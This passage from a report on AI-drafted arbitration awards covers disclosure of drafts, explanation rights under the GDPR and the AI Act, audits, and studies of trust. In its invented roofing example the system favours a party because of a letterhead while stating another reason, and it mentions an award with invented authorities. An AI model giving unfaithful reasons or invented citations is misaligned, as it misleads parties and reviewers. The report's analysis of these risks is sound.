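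Lawyers can prepare for the check. Cain, Spence and colleagues, in *Arbitrators' AI Use*, suggest running submissions through tools that law firms use, such as Harvey or Legora, to see whether a summary picks up the issues that help the client. This is sensible, but it favours parties who can pay for the tools. An institution could reduce that advantage by letting everyone preview the system's summary before filing.

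### The draft the parties never see

The American Arbitration Association says parties cannot review the draft award, though its answer to that question begins, "This is not a black box."

One argument for withholding the system's draft from the parties is that an arbitrator's deliberations are secret. Software has no deliberations to protect, but anyone who compares the draft with the signed award can see where the arbitrator disagreed. The draft may also contain the arbitrator's own views, because in Dechert's account the arbitrator weighs the parties' comments before directing the system to write it.

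The other argument against disclosure is cost, because the losing side would dispute every paragraph, the winning side would reply, and the savings would disappear. Disclosure could also make it harder to reject a bad draft, which is the main purpose of the review. An arbitrator who rejects a draft that the parties have read knows the loser will complain that the draft favored them.

But the parties are the most likely to spot an error, and after the award it is usually too late to correct it. A subcontractor who read "the owner did not approve the trench in writing" could have quickly pointed to exhibit 14. Some courts already share provisional decisions. Many California judges publish tentative rulings before a hearing, and English judges commonly send the lawyers a draft judgment so that they can correct minor errors, but discourage them from rearguing the case.

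Fairness may also require disclosure. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges courts to disclose the relevant documents they hold. No case law yet applies this duty to judicial AI. The argument for disclosure is strongest when the draft relies on a point or authority that neither side raised.

A better arrangement would show the parties the proposed findings of fact and the authorities, without the proposed outcome or the reasoning. They would have two business days and one page to point to an exhibit, a wrong date or a case that does not support what it is cited for. The subcontractor would guess from the finding on written approval that the $9,000 was in danger, but the limits on the reply should prevent a second round of pleading. The arbitrator could still reach any result without visibly overruling the software. This would catch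 few errors of judgment, which the arbitrator would still have to find.

The parties should receive the signed award together with the reasons, a plain list of what the software did, and the deadline for each kind of challenge. Whether they should also learn what the arbitrator changed in the software's output is harder to decide. Seeing the changes would let the losing party quote the software's opinion, which is one more reason to keep the changes sealed unless a court needs them.

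### Legal rights to an explanation

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), an early American case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the six-year prison sentence that Eric Loomis received after a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The program's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the sentencing judge could see how it weighed its inputs. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it required future reports to carry written warnings, including one that the method was secret.

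The AI Arbitrator's summary check works in a similar way, since the parties can verify much of what goes into the system but cannot see the result it proposes. In *Loomis* this approach left a gap, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it. The ruling also doesn't directly help parties in private arbitration, because it rests on a constitutional right to due process that binds the state, and it is authoritative only in Wisconsin.

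The CJEU, the EU's highest court, went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says the company must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. If the company claims trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in private and decide what the person may see.

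The court also accepted that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This suits language models well, because an institution can find this out by rerunning the file with one fact changed.

The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which protects people, not companies, so most parties to a construction arbitration cannot use it. The right to an explanation also requires a decision based solely on automated processing. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that it would apply only to "robot judges", with no person deciding. A 2023 ruling may offer a way around this limit. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* says the court treated a credit score as an automated decision because a third party "draws strongly" on it. A roofer who works alone could argue that an AI draft is also an automated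 decision if the arbitrator signs it unread. But he would have to prove how heavily the arbitrator relied on the draft, which is partly what he would need the explanation to find out.

Article 86 of the AI Act deals with decisions in which a person takes part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer, the person or body using a high-risk AI system, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR takes priority, as AlgoSoc explains.

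Article 86 can apply to private arbitration because an award has legal effects, although some uncertainties remain. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation, which rules out most mediation. A consumer scheme can qualify even if its outcome binds only the trader.

- **Who can ask.** Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2024) left open whether international arbitration is high-risk only when natural persons are concerned. If so, two building companies would have no right to an explanation.
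- **Who must answer.** Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) treats arbitrators as deployers. In international arbitration institutions' *Joint Letter Arbitration Institutions EU AI Act Consultation* (2026), signatories including the American Arbitration Association's international division asked the Commission to exclude institutions' administrative systems, because institutions do not decide cases. That is fair for scheduling software. But an arbitrator who has to explain the AI Arbitrator's role would depend on the association for most of the answer.
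- **Where it applies.** The Act protects affected persons located in the EU, and it can bind deployers elsewhere if someone uses the output in the EU. Daily Jus' *How Does the EU AI Act Apply to Arbitration* (2025) asks whether one party's residence, property against which the winner could enforce the award, or the institution's seat would be enough. The draft guidelines do not settle this.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify a drafting system as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so an arbitrator who receives a request before then could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet. Even after that date, a party can use Article 86 to get an explanation but not a new decision.

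### Explanations that let people object

Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that an explanation should help people contest a decision, and that its form depends on why contesting matters. In Richard Posner's economic view, courts should minimise the combined cost of errors and proceedings, so an explanation in a small case might cost more than it saves. Ronald Dworkin held that people are entitled to win if the law is on their side. His view calls for explanations that expose mistakes, but not for the most accurate procedure whatever the cost. On both views, an explanation that misreports how the system works is of little use.

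Other theories value taking part for its own sake. If the litigant can answer the judge's reasons, it may not matter that those reasons omit some causes of the decision, since human judges' reasons do too. Under a relational theory, the court must listen to people and treat them as equals. Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer this theory because it takes account of how unequal real litigants are. But they recognize that a court could satisfy it with a friendly, false explanation, which they call a "procedural sedative". They therefore want explanations to be faithful and specific to the case, even if this sometimes requires a simpler and less accurate system.

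An invented variation on the roofing case supports their worry. The owner complained on time, and the dispute is whether a stained ceiling came from bad work or a storm. The system favours the roofer partly because of his law firm's letterhead, but the reason given in its draft is that the photographs are inconclusive. The arbitrator agrees and signs. The owner pays for an expert report on the photographs for a second hearing, but the stated reason did not produce the result, and the same system finds the report inconclusive too.

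The proposed remedy works less well here because nobody can yet guarantee a complete account of a language model's reasons, and a simple rule-based system cannot judge a stained ceiling. Metikoš and van Domselaar recognise that requiring interpretable models could ban language models from legal proceedings altogether. It would be enough for this owner if a different person decided the question from the photographs without reading the draft, and she would not need to know about the letterhead.

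Many mistakes also begin outside the model, where they are easy to explain faithfully. A subcontractor who knows nothing about neural networks can act on a true, specific statement such as "The software extracted no text from exhibit 14." That holds even if, as critics of explanation rights argue, it is a fallacy to expect ordinary litigants to audit an AI system. An institution should therefore be able to tell the parties, for each finding, what the system read, what it searched and what it could not read.

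### Ways to challenge the result

| Route | What the party must show | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A slip, such as a sum added up wrongly | None |
| Fresh decision by a person | A request in time, where the rules or contract allow it | None, once the parties know the system's role |
| Appeal | A mistake of law or, in some courts, of fact | Usually none |
| Setting aside | A breach of procedure or another narrow ground | Often essential |

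Correction is inexpensive but covers few kinds of error. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations text on which many countries base their arbitration laws, a party has 30 days to request it unless the parties agree otherwise. The party can also ask for a further award on a claim the arbitrator overlooked. Neither remedy would help the subcontractor in the trench case, because the arbitrator considered the $9,000 and refused it.

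A fresh decision would help an objecting party most. Some American courts already let a party dissatisfied with non-binding arbitration demand a trial. The second decision-maker must work from the file without seeing the draft or the first award, or they may simply approve the first result. A rich company could use a second hearing to exhaust a poor opponent, so the institution might charge a fee and refund it if the result changes. In arbitration, the parties have to agree to such a procedure in advance.

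Parties to a private arbitration cannot appeal unless they have agreed to allow it or local law provides for it, so many losing parties can only ask a court to set the award aside.

Conflict of Laws' *AI in Arbitration* describes two possible grounds for challenging an award under Belgian law. The first is that an award based on opaque AI conclusions lacks proper reasons. This argument looks weak when the award contains clear reasons that the arbitrator has adopted, however the system produced them. The second is that AI materially influenced the tribunal, so the procedure departed from the parties' agreement. Conflict of Laws gives the example of parties who expected human arbitrators. This ground is more promising where nobody disclosed the AI. Parties who opted in to an AI draft would have to show that the arbitrator failed to do the promised review.

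In the trench case, the best evidence would be a log showing that the arbitrator never opened exhibit 14. A court might still treat one unread exhibit as an ordinary mistake. If it annulled the whole award, the subcontractor would lose the $34,000 already won and have to start again, which would probably cost more than $9,000.

The party has to obtain such a log quickly, because US federal law allows three months to challenge an award. The subcontractor should write to the arbitrator and the institution at once, asking them to preserve the record and disclose the part about the software. The arbitrator's bill may help, as it did in the South African case about Dario Milo's draft. An individual in the EU may also be able to use the GDPR or, in time, Article 86. If the institution refuses, the party can ask a court to order disclosure, but may first need some sign that the review failed, such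 as an invented authority or a document the award ignores.

Agreeing on access is much easier before the case begins. The order that lists the system's permitted tasks can also require everyone to preserve the logs and give both sides the right to see the software's part of the record. The institution should send both sides the list of unreadable files before the arbitrator signs, while a subcontractor can still type out the missing email.

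## Arranging an audit by outsiders

A party who challenges an award tests only one decision, usually because something already looks wrong. An audit also has to cover the awards nobody complained about. Its findings depend partly on who carries it out, since the people with the easiest access to the files often have the most to lose from a bad result.

### Who can do it

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Expertise | Tends to miss |
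|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institution's own staff | Low | Everything the institution holds | Know the cases and the software | Faults in arrangements that their managers designed |
| A hired firm | Moderate, because the institution pays | Whatever the contract allows | Usually strong on software, weaker on law | Anything outside the contract |
| A regulator | High | Can demand documents by law | Varies with staff and budget | Problems that produce no complaints |
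| Researchers | High, unless the institution funds them | Mostly public material | Strong on method | Anything confidential |
| A court hearing a challenge | High | Can order disclosure in one case | Strong on law and procedure | Patterns across cases |

The American Arbitration Association supplies the software, the arbitrators and the records for its AI Arbitrator, so its staff would be auditing their employer's work on all three. They should still do the monthly checks, because they can see every file and correct a fault the same day.

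For private arbitration, a hired firm is probably the most practical outsider, but the institution can replace it with a more lenient one the next year. Appointing the firm for one fixed term, agreeing the fee in advance and giving it the right to publish its findings would help keep it independent. The audit team also needs someone who has decided construction disputes, since a statistician would not notice that a draft applied the wrong clause.

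### Why court challenges are a poor audit

Annulled awards are a poor measure of quality, even though courts are independent and their judgments are public. Courts see only the awards that someone challenges, and many losing parties never notice the error or cannot afford to act on it. In the earlier example, 41 of 1,000 signed decisions were wrong. Suppose the losers challenge ten of the decisions, including two of the 41, and a court annuls one. The error rate calculated from annulments would be 0.1%, when the real rate is 4.1%.

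Courts also apply a different test, under which they can uphold an award with the wrong sum but set aside one with the right result because of how the arbitrator reached it. The Quebec award may be an example.

Challenges still show what can go wrong. The judgment in the Quebec case described the invented authorities in detail, and without the challenge the public would probably never have heard of them. An auditor can look for similar failures, but needs a random sample to find out how common they are.

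### What the auditor may see

An auditor who has only the signed awards can check the arithmetic, look up the authorities and see whether the reasons address the arguments they describe. But the awards do not show whether the software lost an exhibit or how much the arbitrator changed the draft. To check those things, the auditor needs the case records, including the original files, the drafts and the log of what the arbitrator opened.

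An auditor with access to the system can run altered cases, such as one with the letterhead removed, and measure how often the system gives different results for the same file. Access to the training data also lets the auditor check whether the institution tested the system on the same cases used to train it.

What an outside auditor can learn depends on its level of access. In Er, Smiley and colleagues' *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2025), the lawyer Daniel Guadalupe asked whether AI awards might repeat biases in past ones, perhaps by favouring owners over contractors in home improvement disputes. Signed awards could show that owners win 60% of the time, but owners may simply have better cases. The case records would show whether the arbitrators or the drafts favoured owners. If the auditor could also run the system, it could swap the parties' identities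 to test whether being the owner affected the result by itself. The training awards might show where the bias came from.

The association can give an auditor the awards it used for training, but not OpenAI's training data for the underlying model. An auditor can answer most questions about errors without OpenAI's data.

### Getting past confidentiality

Arbitration files contain prices, trade secrets and the names of people who never agreed to the arbitration, such as employees and other subcontractors. An institution that promised the parties confidentiality cannot simply hand these files to an auditor.

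Redaction, the removal of identifying details, is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and often incomplete. Even with the names removed, anyone in the local building trade might recognise a dispute over a school roof finished on 1 May. Redaction can also remove evidence that auditors need. Blacking out every date would make it impossible to check whether a 14-day deadline was met, whereas moving all the dates in a file by the same number of days would preserve the time between them. Similarly, replacing company names with invented ones preserves more evidence than blacking them out, as long as each company keeps the same invented name throughout.

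The auditor reads the full files in a secure room, on the institution's computers, and takes away only counts and anonymous descriptions of errors. The institution will want to check those notes for confidential details. It should not be able to use this check to remove findings, so an outside lawyer should settle any disagreement about what the auditor may take.

The simplest remedy is to ask the parties to consent to an audit before the case begins, with the auditor bound by the same duty of confidentiality as the arbitrator. If consent is optional, the audited cases may not be representative. Suppose 40% of parties agree, and 2% of their awards are wrong, compared with 6% of the rest. An audit of the consenting parties would find an error rate of about 2%, although the rate across all parties is 4.4%. An institution could avoid this by making consent a condition of using the AI service,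 provided that parties who refuse can still use ordinary arbitration at a reasonable price.

Auditors can use synthetic cases to test the software and the arbitrator together without putting a real party at risk. The auditor writes a dispute with a known answer, including emails and a badly photographed approval, and sends it through the normal process as if two companies had filed it. Synthetic cases cannot measure how often real parties upload bad photographs, so the auditor still needs a sample of real cases.

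### From the criteria to the published report

The auditor and the institution should agree in writing on what counts as a material error before anyone opens a case file. The criteria should also cover procedural failures, such as an arbitrator signing a decision without opening an important exhibit.

The auditor draws the sample from a complete list of the year's awards. If the institution chooses the cases, it may leave out the embarrassing ones. Even an honest institution's list may have gaps, which the auditor can easily find by comparing the list with the filing fees received.

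If 5% of awards contain a particular defect, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance that all 60 are free of the defect is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. These odds are almost the same whether the institution issued 5,000 awards or 50,000. But if only 1% of awards contain the defect, a sample of 60 has just a 45% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 299.

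The calculation assumes that auditors recognise the defect whenever they see it. If they notice only four instances in five, the chance of finding at least one falls to 91%. Sixty cases are also too few to measure how common a defect is. If three of the 60 awards have it, the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%.

To find wrong results, two experienced arbitrators from outside the institution's roster decide each sampled case again. Each works alone, using the original submissions, and sees neither the draft nor the award. If either reaches a different result, a third arbitrator compares the decisions without knowing which one the parties received, and judges whether the award was wrong or only one of several reasonable answers.

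If the two arbitrators each spent six hours per case at $300 an hour, they would cost $216,000 for 60 cases. An institution with 1,000 cases a year would pay $216 per case, less than a tenth of the AI Arbitrator's $2,500 filing fee. An institution with only 60 cases would pay $3,600 per case, so small institutions might need to share an audit or start with synthetic cases.

The auditors should report mistakes in the drafts separately from mistakes in the signed awards, so that readers can see what the human review achieved. The institution may reply to a finding but should not be able to edit it.

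Deciding what to do for the people affected is harder. By the time an auditor discovers the subcontractor's missing email in the trench case, the deadline for a challenge has probably passed, and the owner has no reason to reopen the award. The institution could promise in advance to tell both parties and to compensate the loser from its own funds or insurance. Because that promise would give the institution a reason to dispute findings, the third arbitrator should make the final decision on them. The institution must also search for other cases with the same fault.

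The published report should give the sample size, the errors of each type, the model version, the auditor's name, and who paid for the audit. Before it knows the result, the institution has to commit to publishing the report.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU does not require an outside audit before a supplier sells a system that drafts judgments. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, suppliers of high-risk systems for the administration of justice assess their own systems, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to check products). Some biometric systems need one. The July 2026 amendments did not change the self-assessment rule, though the Commission has the power to require outside assessment later.

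According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the supplier verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The assessment does not show how many errors the judges in a particular court will catch.

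Once the system is on the market, a national regulator can investigate it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain systems whose supplier also built the underlying model. Systems for the administration of justice are an exception. National authorities supervise them, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A company that sells its own model as a judgment-drafting tool will therefore answer to a regulator in each country.

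That regulator will be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. It gets full access to the supplier's documentation and to the training and testing data, where it needs them for its work. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

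These powers are much stronger than a hired auditor would normally have. But the regulator must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. It can test a court's software, but it probably cannot have 60 judgments decided again or ask a judge why she accepted a draft. The courts would have to arrange those checks themselves, perhaps by asking retired judges to do them. Private arbitrators are less clearly protected, because the provision refers to "judicial authorities".

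### What New York's hiring audits taught

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's rate divided by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is far lower.

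For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices from only 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgment, for example because the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, so when a report or notice is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law does not cover its tool.

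An arbitral institution could avoid a similar duty by describing its software as an analytical tool and insisting that the arbitrator gives it no special weight. A duty to audit should therefore depend on something outsiders can check, such as whether the software writes a draft decision.

The audits that did appear were often incomplete. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. They also showed that accounting for missing data could put many tools below the 0.8 ratio.

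In an invented example, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.84 times the men's. Another 40 applicants did not give their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the women's rate would be 52 in 140, and the ratio would fall to 0.74. An audit of arbitration awards could go wrong in the same way if it left out every case with unreadable exhibits.

Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central archives and standard formats, both of which an arbitral institution could adopt at little cost.

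The rules were also vague. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm had built software to help employers comply, described difficulties with the law's data and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

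Enforcement was weaker still. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about automated hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer.

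The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a department that relies on complaints and never receives most of them will have little evidence either way. Arbitration has the same weakness, since a subcontractor who doesn't know that the software failed to read an exhibit won't complain about it.

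WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department has since gained funding, staff and a more aggressive commissioner. It is not yet clear whether the hiring audits will benefit.

### What institutions publish and what outsiders want

The American Arbitration Association has described the AI Arbitrator's workflow, training data, testing and expected savings. In Er and colleagues, the construction lawyers Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler credited the association with taking active steps towards transparency. But it has not published an error rate or the number of drafts that were changed.

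Outsiders have asked for more specific information. Shortly before the launch, Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* suggested that parties would want to know whether the human reviewer had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case, and on what basis. The firm saw no sign that the association would tell them. Omer Er wanted institutions to disclose the extent of the AI's involvement and the data behind it, under rules that parties could not waive. Bates and Torres-Fowler called for continuing validation and documented quality controls, and thought the service's success would depend partly on "demonstrable accuracy".

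The association could meet much of this demand with annual totals of awards issued, drafts changed in substance, reasons for the changes, and errors an outside auditor found afterwards. The number of changed drafts means little without the audit result. Figures for each arbitrator would have to wait because they could reveal who had handled a particular dispute. Bates and Torres-Fowler reported in December 2025 that fewer than ten arbitrators were available for the service.

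## Whether showing the reasoning makes people trust the decision

Institutions that explain their decisions and publish audit results usually hope that doing so will make people trust them more. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people to rate decisions in made-up cases, and the ratings measure several different things.

### Trust, fairness and acceptance

In the invented roofing case, suppose the owner loses her $6,000 deduction because she complained too late. She trusts the decision if she would rely on it without checking it herself. Perceived procedural fairness is how fair she thinks the process was, apart from whether she won. She accepts the loss if she pays and does not challenge the award. Trust is warranted if it rises and falls with the system's reliability.

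She could have any of these without the others. She may think the process was fair and the arbitrator wrong. She may distrust the whole arrangement and still pay, because a challenge would cost more than $6,000. She may fully trust a system that gets one case in five wrong. A study showing that explanations raise fairness ratings therefore doesn't show that losers will accept their losses, or that the system deserves trust.

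*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes earlier research in which people rated a process as fairer when they could speak and felt heard, even if their views had little influence on the result. But people can feel heard when nobody has listened, so a high fairness rating is poor evidence that anyone listened to them.

### Experiments with AI judges

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They gave each participant a story in which a man called John Smith loses: an arbitrator refuses to refund his $2,500 camera, or a court denies him bail or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. Participants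 then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change in the story | Effect on rating, 1,710 people, all three stories | Effect on rating, 5,086 people, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Smith has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is easy to understand | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the larger experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised ratings by about as much as replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered them. An algorithm that offered both would therefore be rated about the same as a human judge who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". But the two features improved the human judge's ratings about as much as the algorithm's, so a human judge who offers both is still rated higher than an algorithm that does.

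All these effects are small. The standard errors imply that ratings typically varied by about 1.8 points from one participant to another, which is six times the effect of an understandable decision.

The participants also didn't see any reasoning. Those in the "understandable" group read that the decision-maker had used a flowchart that anyone could follow, while the others read that nobody could describe the process in simple terms. The experiment measured the effect of promising a clear explanation, and someone could make the same promise about a system that produced terrible explanations.

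The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. When a person decided, the average rating was about 3.6 in the camera arbitration, 4.6 in the bail case and 5.0 in the sentencing case. The arbitration may have been rated lower because participants sympathised with the customer, or because they disliked that the seller's terms forced him into arbitration. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but an arbitral institution should not assume that people start with the same opinion of arbitrators as of judges.

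Chen and colleagues also examined why participants rated the algorithm lower in the bail experiment. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, and a feeling that Smith had less chance to speak for only 2%. This analysis was exploratory and relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. If it is roughly right, publishing an AI system's error rate would improve its reputation more than giving it a sympathetic tone.

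### Reasons about the particular case

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 participants in Germany read letters from public authorities about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, a child's daycare place, and admission to a master's programme. The letters came from a person or an automated system, and gave one of four explanations or none. The table shows how much each explanation raised the fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave only the result.

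| Explanation in the letter | Decision by a person | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why this applicant got this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case had the largest effect, especially for automated decisions. With no explanation, automated decisions scored about 0.6 points below human ones, but with individual reasons the gap was about 0.2. This is the best evidence here that showing reasons improves perceived fairness. The result also supports telling a subcontractor "the software found no written approval for the trench" instead of reciting the contract's rule on extra work.

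Henning and Langenbach included the statement in the first row of the table, that the authority followed the regulations, as a placebo. It gives applicants no information, because every authority is supposed to follow the regulations, but it still raised the ratings. When a person decided on university admission, it did about as well as the individual reasons. This is less encouraging, because an institution could apparently gain some goodwill without explaining anything.

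Participants separately rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the authority had treated the applicant, but the two ratings were very closely correlated (0.88), so Henning and Langenbach averaged them. When people rate the fairness of a procedure, they may largely be rating its result.

The letters were also much simpler than most arbitration awards. The daycare letter, for instance, explained that the chosen centres had no free places. Henning and Langenbach leave open how reasons would work in decisions that are contested or require discretion, which are common in arbitration. They did not test a letter that gave wrong reasons.

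### The effect of winning

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, compared the effect of explaining a decision with the effect of giving people what they wanted. They told 929 people in Germany that an AI system would allocate work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and received their chosen option in two of the four scenarios. Before each result, one group saw no explanation, another saw a short list of the factors the system used, and a third saw a technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

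A favourable result was the strongest predictor of every rating: fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. The explanations made no detectable difference. Esch and colleagues had expected them to matter most to people who lost, but found evidence against that too. For acceptance, a model without an effect of explanation fitted the data about 300 times better than a model with one. That ratio depends partly on the effect sizes assumed in advance, and the researchers kept their software's default settings, so it may overstate the evidence against an effect.

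This seems to contradict Henning and Langenbach, but the explanations were different. Esch and colleagues told people before the result how the system worked in general, while Henning and Langenbach's most effective letters told applicants why they had received a particular result. A losing party may care much more about the reasons for their own result. However, giving only the general rule also raised the ratings of automated decisions by about half a point in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, so the type of explanation probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Participants in the allocation study also knew that the system's decisions would not affect them, and none of its scenarios was a legal dispute.

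Satisfaction surveys are a bad way to judge a dispute-resolution system because winning strongly affects how people answer. In a dispute over one payment, one party wins and the other loses whether the award is right or wrong. If trust depended only on winning, the parties' average trust would be the same for a perfect system as for a coin toss.

People in the allocation study also rated the AI more favourably on tasks they considered mechanical. Parties might therefore accept a program's interest calculation more readily than its judgement about a stained ceiling.

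### The effect of a human name

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to rate the same kind of legal decision after learning that it came from a person, an AI system, or both together. Participants rated decisions by AI alone as significantly less fair, both in procedure and in how the judge treated people. Joint decisions scored much like human ones.

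If the three groups were equal in size, each had 88 people, and a comparison that small would have roughly a 50% chance of missing a gap like the one Chen and colleagues found. Joint decisions may therefore carry a smaller penalty that the experiment could not detect.

Demir and colleagues conclude that joint decisions may preserve trust while saving time. But participants responded to a description of who made the decision. In the earlier example of two institutions with the same override rate, careless reviewers signed six times as many wrong decisions as careful ones. Both institutions could truthfully call their awards joint decisions and would presumably get the same fairness ratings.

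### What surveys of lawyers can show

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi. Arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not. This difference doesn't establish that experience produces trust, although the title suggests it does.

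For example, suppose 100 lawyers rate their trust in AI at 8 out of 10, another 100 rate theirs at 4, and using AI never changes anyone's rating. Because trust makes lawyers more likely to use AI, 80 of the first group use it, compared with 20 of the second. The users' average trust is then (80 × 8 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 7.2, and the non-users' average is 4.8. A survey would show a gap of 2.4 points even though using AI had no effect on trust.

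Lawyers who use AI may also trust it more for other reasons. Those who caught it inventing a case may have stopped using it, leaving the satisfied ones as users. Lawyers at large firms may have better tools and more routine work. To find out whether use causes trust, researchers could randomly give some arbitrators access to a tool, as the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT did with judges, and measure everyone's trust before and after. Even a clear increase in trust might only mean that the arbitrators had become complacent.

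LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, suggests the opposite. It reports that 94% had adopted generative AI, but that regular use had done little to reduce worries about inaccurate output, and that these worries seemed to be growing. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since a lawyer can trust a tool more than a colleague does and still worry about it. Both sponsors also have a commercial interest in the findings. LexisNexis found that 81% of lawyers felt more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources, up from 70% a year earlier, and its main product is legal sources.

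Surveys of attitudes are hard to interpret even when the sample is large. White & Case's *International Arbitration Survey* (2025) received 2,402 responses and included 117 interviews, and many respondents were willing to let AI help calculate damages. Institutions can use this result to judge what the market will accept, but they would need to know how often the calculations are wrong to judge whether respondents are right to be comfortable.

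### The argument from transparency to trust

In the American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future*, the association asks why people demand transparency from AI when they trust human decision-makers whose thinking they cannot see. It argues that well-designed AI can be more transparent and easier to audit than a person. There is something in this, since an institution can rerun software on an altered file but cannot do that with a judge. To get from there to justified trust in a particular award, though, the argument needs four premises:

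1. The stated reasons are faithful, so they report what in fact produced the result.
2. The people who read the reasons understand them.
3. Those people can tell good reasons from bad ones.
4. Their trust rises when the reasons are good and falls when they are bad.

**Faithfulness.** The reasons a model gives sometimes leave out a detail that changed the result, as the tests with planted details showed. Sound reasons can still justify a decision that somebody has checked, but people who trust the system also expect its next decision to be right. If the reasons don't mention that a law firm's letterhead influenced the decision, readers get the wrong idea of when the system is likely to fail.

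In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, people who found a decision easier to understand also tended to rate it as fairer. But the participants rated their own understanding, and people can feel they understand an explanation without being able to use it. A better test is to ask a reader what would have happened if the owner had complained on 10 May instead of 20 May. Someone who has understood the roofing award will say that the deduction would then have been open to argument. A homeowner may fail this test even if her lawyer passes it, so an institution should test them separately. Too much detail in an explanation can also reduce trust, according to earlier work that Henning and Langenbach cite.

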